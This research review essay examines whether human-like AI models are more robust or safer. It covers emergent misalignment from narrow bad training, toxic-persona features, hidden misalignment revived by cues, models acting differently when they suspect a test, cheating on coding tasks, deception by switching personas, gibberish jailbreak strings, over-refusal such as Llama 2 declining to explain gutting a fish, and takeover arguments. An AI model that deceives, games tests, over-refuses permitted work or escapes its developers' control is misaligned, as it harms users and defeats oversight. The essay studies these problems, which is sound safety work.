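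An earlier result by Dapello and colleagues (2020) calls for more caution. They reported that a network resisted adversarial examples better after they added a simulation of the first stage of the visual cortex to its front. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to retest seven such models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They had to leave the models out because the design alters or hides the gradients that many attacks follow to find a damaging change. An attack can fail for that reason even when the model is still vulnerable, so Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests overestimated the benefit. Their objection does not apply directly to training on brain recordings.

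Hoak and colleagues then compared 118 other vision models on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to primate brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in resistance to attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with resistance under the stronger ones. Ordinary engineering tests, such as accuracy on distorted pictures, were better predictors, explaining up to 27%.

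Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors than the averages. The strongest mostly concerned texture and shape, such as whether a model classifies a cat-shaped object covered in elephant skin by its shape or its texture. Among 106 benchmarks, a few would correlate well by chance, but it is unlikely that so many of them would concern the same subject. Measuring a specific similarity to humans may therefore be useful even though a general human-likeness score is not.

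Models can also become more robust or more accurate without becoming more like a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine networks trained on adversarial examples to make them robust were no closer to monkey visual cortex than ordinary networks were. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports that networks built for accuracy are becoming less like the brain region that Dapello and colleagues tried to match. Similarly, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, before they applied their training, the smallest of three versions of a classifier generally matched human judgements best.

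### Why both high and low alignment can help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, offer an explanation for some of these mixed results. They compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements by 1,200 people, and tested how well each model learned new categories from a few examples. The most human-like models did best, but the least human-like did better than those in the middle, so a graph of performance against alignment is U-shaped.

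They had predicted the U from information theory. Suppose Alice wants to teach Bob about an object he has never seen. She can only answer questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a chair?" Bob interprets each answer using his own sense of what is similar, and ε is the probability that his view of any such comparison is the opposite of hers. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

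C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If Alice and Bob always agree, ε is 0 and each answer carries one bit. If they disagree 10% of the time, C falls to 0.53 bits, and Bob needs nearly twice as many answers. At 50% disagreement, C is 0 and he learns nothing. But at 90%, C is 0.53 again, because Bob can reverse each answer and be right 90% of the time.

This explains the left side of the U only for models that disagree with people more than half the time. A model whose sense of similarity is unrelated to ours would disagree with us about half the time, which is the worst rate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that the BEiT family of models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Part of the left side may therefore reflect how developers built those models.

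The models showed the same pattern on difficult pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of five models from each part of the range, using one of the three measures of alignment.

| Pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that tend to fool models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
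| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These large differences come from comparing extremes. Across all 491 models, after controlling for ordinary accuracy, how far a model's alignment was from average, in either direction, had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.24 with its accuracy on these pictures, which accounts for at most 6% of the variation. It accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example, and the relationship was weaker on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures people had judged.

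Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often enough for good performance but not necessary for it. Their study did not change any model's alignment, so "often enough" overstates the evidence. If the U-shaped relationship between alignment and performance is real, developers could make a model that is very unlike humans worse by making it slightly more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues may have avoided this by taking their models most of the way to the human limit.

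### Learning what people value

Sharing people's sense of similarity might also help a system learn what they object to. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot whose owner scolds it for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that other harmful acts are wrong too, without trying each one. It can do this only if it already groups those acts with stealing.

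Researchers tested the idea on 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People scored the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from 16 language models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four GPT models.

A simple learning program received each set of similarities and could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose an action from a small selection and received a reward close to that action's morality score. When an action earned a high reward, the program raised its reward estimates for similar actions. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

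Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher scores and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both during and after learning. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, and the results were similar except for ratings of how difficult an action is, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. As a check, they also rewarded the programs for the number of characters in each description. Human similarities were not the best guide in that case, as hoped.

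When the researchers scrambled the similarities enough in a simulation, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately.

The study by Wynn and colleagues is good evidence that a shared sense of similarity can help a learner make fewer harmful choices while learning people's values. But the experiment was tiny, and the learners were simple programs that used similarities taken from a language model. The researchers did not retrain any language model to be more human-like, so the better sets of similarities may have come from models that were better in other ways too. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues warn against using the data to decide whether a model is safe. The programs' only objective was a high rating, so the experiment also cannot show whether a system that understands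 people's values will act on them.

### Experiments on language models

The closest studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 do not settle whether making a model more human-like makes it more reliable. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used judgements about sets of three concepts to identify which features of a language model are associated with human-like representations. Layer width predicted alignment with human representations better than model size or the amount of training text. The study calls for experiments that train models with different ingredients to establish cause. It did not test whether the more human-like models were more reliable.

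Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, identified traits that distinguish human-like conversation, combined them into a single score, and trained language models of several sizes to raise it. People found a model trained this way more human-like to talk to, while the models' overall performance stayed the same. A developer can apparently make a model sound more like a person without making it better or worse at its work, as one would expect if the score concerns manner. Human-likeness of this kind is therefore not a sign of reliability.

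Human-likeness and performance diverge in the case of memory. The language models that best match human reading times are not the ones that predict text best, so choosing a model by that match would yield a less accurate one. A model that forgot digits as people do would also be a poor choice for copying account numbers. Fading memory helped models learn language but did not make them more like human readers.

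### Unusual inputs

A model can match people on ordinary material but differ from them on strange material. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues looked for such differences in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (2023). They chose pairs of sentences that two language models ranked differently by probability, then asked people which sentence in each pair was more probable. Because the models ranked each pair differently, at least one had to differ from any given person's answer. The researchers found mismatches between models and people that had not shown up with ordinary sentences.

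Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the same idea to images. They took four classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples and searched for pictures that two of them would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 pictures, and for each one, ten people chose between the two labels.

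Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be about 50%, the same as guessing, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each person. The scores show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

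*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with sentences that made no sense, on which language models matched people less well and less consistently. The correlation with human judgements on these sentences was between 0.45 and 0.75 for GPT-4 but close to zero for Llama. Even on sensible sentences, the models matched people's ratings much better than they matched the pattern of similarities among sentences, so a developer who checked only the ratings would overestimate how human-like the models are.

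### When the score becomes the target

Training a model to score higher on human-likeness can weaken any connection between the score and reliability. Suppose existing models that say "I'm not sure" as often as people do also make fewer serious mistakes. A developer could train a model to say it at the human rate but in the wrong places. The score would rise, and users would have a false reason to trust the answers that came without a warning.

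Hasan and colleagues reduce this danger by building their score from traits that a developer can inspect. If a model shows too much of one trait, someone can find out which. But inspection helps only with side effects that somebody thinks to look for, and it cannot show that the traits are related to reliability.

A model's human-likeness score can also rise so high that it no longer measures resemblance to an individual person. On the widely different categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues' models matched the majority choice 66% to 69% of the time, while one person typically matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. Such a model is closer to an average of people than to any one of them. That may be an advantage, and the researchers say that "perfect alignment to human performance may not always be desirable", given how flawed human judgement is. But if the best model leaves out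 some human flaws, a developer needs a standard other than human-likeness to decide which ones.

### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests show how a model will act in use only if it acts much the same way in both settings. A language model that detected signs of a test might act differently, for example by answering more cautiously than it would in ordinary work. A good score would then show only how the model behaves when those signs are present.

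Tests of human-likeness may be especially easy for a language model to recognise. Many come from well-known psychology experiments, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, that are probably described in its training text. A model could give the textbook human answer because it recognises the experiment, then respond quite differently when the same problem appears in a spreadsheet. The vision experiments can't show whether this happens, because an image classifier only labels pictures.

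*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Researchers usually measure human-likeness in controlled tests like those used in audits. They could check the result by looking for the same pattern of errors in records of ordinary use, where the model is less likely to treat its input as a test.

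## Can an AI assistant's behaviour be predicted by treating it as a human-like character?

People behave consistently enough for others to predict what they will do. For example, someone who cheats customers is more likely than most people to cheat on taxes. If AI assistants have similarly consistent characters, a developer could predict what one will do in a new situation by asking what a person with that character would do, even if the underlying network is strange. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, argues that this is a good way to predict assistants' behaviour.

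### From many characters to one

The theory starts with pre-training. To predict how a story continues, a network has to keep track of what its characters know and want. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the network before post-training) the start of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call such characters personas. The training text contains real people, fictional villains and imaginary AI systems such as HAL 9000, and the network learns to simulate them all.

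Post-training then trains the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. At first this character could be almost anyone, including someone rude or manipulative. According to the theory, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. By Bayes' rule, characters who would probably give the answer in the example become more likely, and others less likely. The table uses invented numbers to show how these probabilities change after one example in which the Assistant writes insecure code that nobody asked for.

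| Possible Assistant | Probability before | Chance of writing this code | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and helpful | 90% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Careless | 9.9% | 5% | 78% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 8% |

If the user had asked for insecure code to show a class, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would have barely changed the probabilities.

Post-training on good answers should narrow the range of Assistant characters a model might play to mostly helpful ones, and the conversation so far narrows it further. Marks and colleagues do not claim that asking what the Assistant would do always gives the right answer. Post-training can teach skills that no character learned in pre-training had, and the network sometimes stops playing the Assistant. For example, when a user asks it to repeat a word over and over, the output can degenerate into text resembling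 raw training data.

According to the theory, the character is human-like, not the network. It makes sense to discuss the motives of David, a character the network wrote about, but Marks and colleagues think it is much riskier to attribute motives to the network itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is what a person would say, but the network had added them differently. This is consistent with the theory. However, the theory does require the network to represent the Assistant's traits much as it represents the traits of people in text, which researchers can check.

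Anthropic's summary of the theory, *Persona selection model*, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default. The company says it would not know how to train an assistant that did not behave this way.

### Insecure code and its side effects

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad output. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure answers when the users had asked for them for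 a legitimate purpose.

The last comparison fits the theory well. The code was the same in both cases, but it suggested that its writer meant harm only when no one had asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions in each field and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

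Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers instead of giving the model wrong answers to copy. This model became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the network already represented.

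Behaviour learned in one context can spread to others without involving malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. A shift to a 19th-century character can explain this, but a general tendency towards bad behaviour cannot.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

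If bad examples do harm because of what they imply about the Assistant, a developer should be able to prevent the harm by changing what they imply. To test this, Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each bad example during training (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). When they removed the instruction afterwards, the models still had the narrow bad habit but showed much less broad misalignment in all three settings. In a 2025 paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues rewrote the training requests to ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the test provided. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

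Dubiński and colleagues found that this method and others can hide the problem instead of removing it. They retested models that had seemed well behaved, adding cues from the training data to the questions.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% (the user is bored on a fishing trip) |
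| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (the answer must be a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% (the answer is for teaching materials) |

The first two results are compatible with the theory, which allows different contexts to bring out different Assistants. The third is harder to reconcile with it. Writing insecure code for a teacher shows no malice, so a mention of teaching should not bring out a malicious Assistant. The effect may depend on the model, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same cue.

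Another of their experiments is even harder to explain by treating the model as a human-like character. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", they often did, although no sensible person would read that as a request to become Hitler. The rates varied greatly between training runs, and a different training instruction mostly avoided the problem.

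*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that bring the behaviour back most strongly put the network into an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than measures based on its wording. An instruction and its opposite share a subject and most of their words, so they could easily produce similar internal states. Developers looking for dangerous prompts may do better to measure those states than to ask how a person would interpret the words.

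### Traits inside the network

To find out what had changed in the misaligned models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Hanna and Mueller had separated a network's activity into features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, which it learned from GPT-4o's activity on pre-training text. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see what it did:

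h′ = h + αv

Here h is the network's activity at a token in one layer, v is the direction of the feature, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α weakens the feature.

Wang and colleagues identified ten features linked to the misbehaviour of the badly trained models. Strengthening the one with the strongest effect made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it suppressed the badly trained models' misbehaviour. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm. The effects of changing the toxic persona feature are causal evidence that something the network uses to represent bad characters in text also drives the Assistant's bad behaviour.

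*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports the same kind of control in four open models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, while changing features in misaligned models returned their behaviour to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

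A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which adding such a vector produced the trait. Instructions and training also shifted the model's activity along these vectors. This suggests that training a model to flatter and asking it to flatter change some of the same things inside it.

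The Assistant also has an identifiable place among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity of several open models as they played many kinds of character. The direction along which the characters differed most measures how Assistant-like a character is, with helpful professionals near the Assistant's end. According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists before post-training, and pushing a model away from the Assistant's end seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. Emotional conversations can also make a model drift in that direction. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* reports that limiting this drift by keeping activity along the axis within bounds prevented some harmful answers.

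*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that post-training makes the Assistant structurally distinct from other characters inside the network. Some post-trained models can recognise text they wrote, which base models cannot do, and the paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant. The way a network represents a character in a novel may therefore not fully explain how it represents the Assistant.

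### Emotions

AI assistants sometimes express feelings that nobody seems to have trained them to express. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its reasoning got worse when it did. Marks and colleagues think the network was predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would react. They also mention a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds both to stories about people panicking and to a threat to shut the model down.

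Anthropic researchers published a study of emotion concepts in a language model in April 2026. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, concludes from the study's experiments that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and treatment could be useful for language models. According to the commentary, it is debatable whether the results reveal anything about emotion in brains.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested when networks acquire their representations of emotion. Simple classifiers detected emotion as accurately in the internal activity of base models as in that of models trained to follow instructions. The paper presents this as direct support for the theory, since post-training had evidently not created the representations. The support is limited because any network that predicts human writing well needs to represent whether a passage is sad or angry. Detecting these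 representations also does not show that they affect the Assistant's behaviour.

*Whether, Not Which* also used passages, written with clinical expertise, that convey an emotion without naming it. These passages revealed that the networks separate detecting that a text is emotional from identifying which emotion it expresses. The paper counts the method's success as further evidence for the theory. This evidence is less convincing, because psychologists' materials can help researchers study a network that is nothing like a person, as Hanna and Mueller's garden-path sentences did.

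### What an audit could look for

Developers worry that an advanced system might deceive them in a way that bears no resemblance to human deception, so that they would not recognise it even with full access to the network. Marks and colleagues give three reasons to be more hopeful:

1. If the Assistant is a human-like character, its dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.
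2. The network should represent those traits much as it does for people in text, so researchers can use stories about liars to learn what deception looks like inside it.
3. The traits should be active while the model is running, where a monitor can detect them.

Auditors could then draw up a list of worrying traits and search for each one. Anthropic already does this before releasing models.

Wang and colleagues' results give this some support. When they mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with just 5% bad examples, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and scored 0% on the same test.

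Those early rises in the feature may have reflected a tendency towards misaligned answers that ordinary questions did not bring out. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to format them as Python strings. The two groups used different data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Wang and colleagues explain why real audits would be harder. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and could easily provoke it. They could also compare each model with a copy from just before a short period of narrow training. A company auditing a finished model may not know what has gone wrong, and months of varied training separate the model from its base version.

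### Mistakes no person would make

AI assistants have made some very odd mistakes, whereas a human-like character should make human-like ones. Marks and colleagues discuss models that could do advanced mathematics but said that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, and others that miscounted the R's in "strawberry". They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, but told the user it was incorrect, then corrected itself in the same answer and apologised.

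Marks and colleagues attribute errors such as miscounting letters to the network, which they liken to an author, rather than to the Assistant, the character it portrays. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the digits as a coded message to the reader. Only in the last case is the novelist doing something other than portraying the character as well as possible. Similarly, a network that cannot count letters cannot portray an Assistant who counts them correctly.

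This explains "strawberry" well, because networks process tokens rather than letters, which is an independent reason to expect trouble with spelling. It is less convincing for 9.11, since the models could handle much harder mathematics. Ignorance cannot explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about 3 + 5, because its reasoning already contained the right answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers no to yes-or-no questions about simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare it to an actor who has received contradictory directions.

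Researchers have found attacks that use strings of near-gibberish to make a model comply with harmful requests, though nobody would expect such strings to persuade a person. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting an author drunk, where the author is the network and the Assistant is its character. The comparison may well be right, but the answer is just as harmful whether the character has changed or the network has portrayed it badly.

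If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the character theory and strange behaviour is attributed to the limits of the network that produces the character, then no mistake can count against the theory. Researchers could address this by testing the network's abilities separately. For example, they could have a model's base network complete sorted lists of decimals, with no Assistant involved. If the network reliably put 9.9 above 9.11 but the Assistant still got the comparison wrong, inability would not explain the error, and a defender of the theory would have to explain why a knowledgeable character makes it.

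Marks and colleagues accept that the theory predicts human-like intentions, and that the network's abilities limit how well the Assistant carries them out. A hospital could use the theory to predict that an assistant will try to give the correct dose of a drug, but not when it will get the dose wrong. The theory therefore gives little support to the argument that human-like mistakes make models easier to predict.

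### Could any result count against the theory?

A reader of the forum version, *The persona selection model*, raised the same problem about emergent misalignment. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are bad at security rather than evil, so the authors could also have claimed success if training on insecure code had made no model malicious. The reader wanted the authors to make surprising predictions in advance.

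A co-author replied that the training code did not look like ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of the examples, for instance, gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. The co-author also argued that what matters is whether malice is more common after training than before, and it is.

The invented numbers in the earlier table give some support to both sides. One insecure answer raises the probability of a malicious Assistant from 0.1% to 8%, as the author would expect, but a careless Assistant is still about ten times as likely, as the reader would expect. If each new example counted as fresh evidence, the probability of a malicious Assistant would reach 91% after three examples and near certainty long before 6,000. Yet the author says that broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models. The theory therefore predicts which way training will push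 a model but not how far. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that training simply updates probabilities.

The reader conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away, and later work has produced more direct tests. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about human characters. In some stories, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the Assistant began to do the same. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, so this result goes beyond the theory's formal statement, which concerns training on the Assistant's own answers. But it suggests that the network treats the Assistant as "just another character".

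If post-training mostly selects a character that the network already knew, researchers should also be able to learn a lot about a finished assistant by questioning its base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tests this prediction on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, such as long lists of numbers. The paper's main finding is that base models can detect intentions that prompted classifiers miss, which is consistent with the prediction. This is stronger evidence than another explanation of insecure code would be, because the base model could have turned out to be no help.

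### One character or a patchwork?

Character predicts a person's behaviour because traits go together in people. Someone who lies for profit probably has other faults that an acquaintance could guess. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that post-training may build the Assistant from fragments of many people in the training text. Such an Assistant could have a combination of values that no single person holds, including some its developers never intended. An auditor who inferred its other traits from one could then be badly wrong.

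*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews a related objection, that language models behave too inconsistently to be explained by a coherent set of beliefs and desires. It also finds growing evidence that dedicated mechanisms support some characters, including the Assistant and an "evil" one. Marks and colleagues can accept some inconsistency because they never claimed that the Assistant is a single, stable character. But the more Assistants their theory allows, the more a developer needs to know about the context to predict how the model will behave.

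Another reader thought that Marks and colleagues exaggerate when they call AI assistants "astonishingly human-like". Assistants can write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired or bored, and they start each session with no memory of the last except what is in their notes. This reader would bet that a network trained on the writings of an alien civilisation would have more in common with our networks than our networks have with people. A third reader replied that the training text matters more than this suggests, because a network trained on alien writing could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma.

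### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may be skewed, because features that a network learned in pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it acquired later. Researchers would then keep finding human-like traits because those are the ones their tools can find. Wang and colleagues' method carries this risk, since their autoencoder learned its features from pre-training text. Other studies have found features that exist only after post-training. These made up less than 1% of the total in one study, but some concern refusals and responses to false information, which are important for safety.

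A more serious possibility is that the network has its own goals. On one extreme view, the network is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", after the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories) that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

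One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then had the network continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the message, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be in the user's voice. That could mean that the network has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything it writes.

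Between the two extremes, a network might learn a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob, who can truthfully deny knowing, whenever the Olympics come up. Both methods deceive the user, but an auditor searching for signs of human deception might miss the second because no character is lying. A reader suggested testing this by training a detector on an Assistant that lies and checking whether the detector also flags a network that switches characters.

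Longer reinforcement learning could make such mechanisms more common. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning without any human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from simulating people. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop goals outside any character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed the theory getting worse at predicting behaviour, but they describe this as an intuitive impression, not a measurement.

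One reader, citing the scenario *AI 2027*, expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it can no longer be distinguished from the network. The result would still be a single agent descended from the helpful character, but it might no longer resemble anyone in the training text. If that happened, stories about human liars would be a poorer guide to what deception looks like inside the network, and auditors would need examples from the model's own behaviour.

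## Would a more human-like model be safer?

A model with human-like motives and mistakes may be safer than an equally capable model whose inner workings are strange, because people have long experience of one another and none of alien minds. But a human-like model might also lie, hold grudges and seek power, as people do, and a reviewer who thinks the way the model does may overlook its mistakes.

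### Strange drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that minds unlike ours would be dangerous in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who disagrees with them, sets out their argument in a talk from December 2025:

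1. Current training methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour during training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a world that people would find worthless.

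The first step rests partly on a comparison with evolution. Soares explains on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily, but the same taste began to make people ill once they invented Oreos and Doritos. An AI that learns to be helpful may likewise have a drive that leads to helpful behaviour only while its options are limited. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI that comes to find people's approval rewarding. With more power, it might find that drugging people gets the most approval.

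In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI on human writing doesn't necessarily make it more like us. They give the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Learning this wouldn't make her drunk. If it did, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and her predictions would get worse. People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, which works because human brains are built alike. A network starts out nothing like a person, so it has less reason to predict people that way.

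The persona selection model also separates the network from the character it plays, so the actress analogy does not refute it. The disagreement is over what controls the choice of character. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares count emergent misalignment as mildly good news, because good habits might spread through a model as bad ones do. But they doubt that a network's concept of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. Llama 2, for instance, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also say that a network can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, and that what matters is "the machinery that picks which mask to put forward".

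The comparison with evolution has a weakness. Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But language models learn during pre-training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful, so those concepts are available to shape their motives.

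Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of such AIs will be strange. One piece of evidence is a transcript in which an OpenAI model reasons about whether to cheat on a task and drifts into phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade". It is unclear what such phrases mean, if anything.

### From strange to catastrophic

Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks only for himself in it. He uses "human-like motives" to mean motives built from human concepts, and in his view even these can be disastrous. An AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would have human-like motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

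In the essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that future AIs will have strange motives, and will therefore do things that nobody intended on some inputs. This leads to disaster only if the odd behaviour takes a catastrophic form and occurs on the inputs that matter, such as when an AI has a real chance to copy itself out of its developer's control. An AI that responded to such a chance by writing a poem would be behaving oddly but doing no harm. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's behaviour will be imperfect somewhere, and do too little to show that it will be catastrophic on the inputs that matter.

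An adversarial example can make an image classifier label a gorilla as a school bus, so classifiers evidently do not recognise things as people do. Yet Carlsmith observes that they label new pictures decently well, including many unlike those they trained on. An AI with strange motives might similarly follow instructions safely in new situations.

Carlsmith also argues that a safe assistant does not need perfect values. Yudkowsky calls a system a "sovereign AI" if people would trust it to shape the whole future without accepting any correction. Small flaws in its values could be fatal, because it would pursue those values as far as possible. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce a sovereign AI that deserves this trust, and would not want a human in that position either. But developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions without seizing power. Such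 an assistant mainly needs to reject certain actions.

To show how an AI with strange motives could still be safe, Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is just as safe if the two concepts agree whenever a lie would help it gain power. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about whether some far-fetched statement counts as a lie, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where you would trust Sally.

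For an AI to attempt a takeover, its desire for power also has to outweigh its objections to taking power and its fear of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more. Carlsmith replies that such a drive makes takeover worth attempting only if the attempt has almost no downside for the AI. That might be true of a superintelligence, but developers can limit the opportunities of less capable systems.

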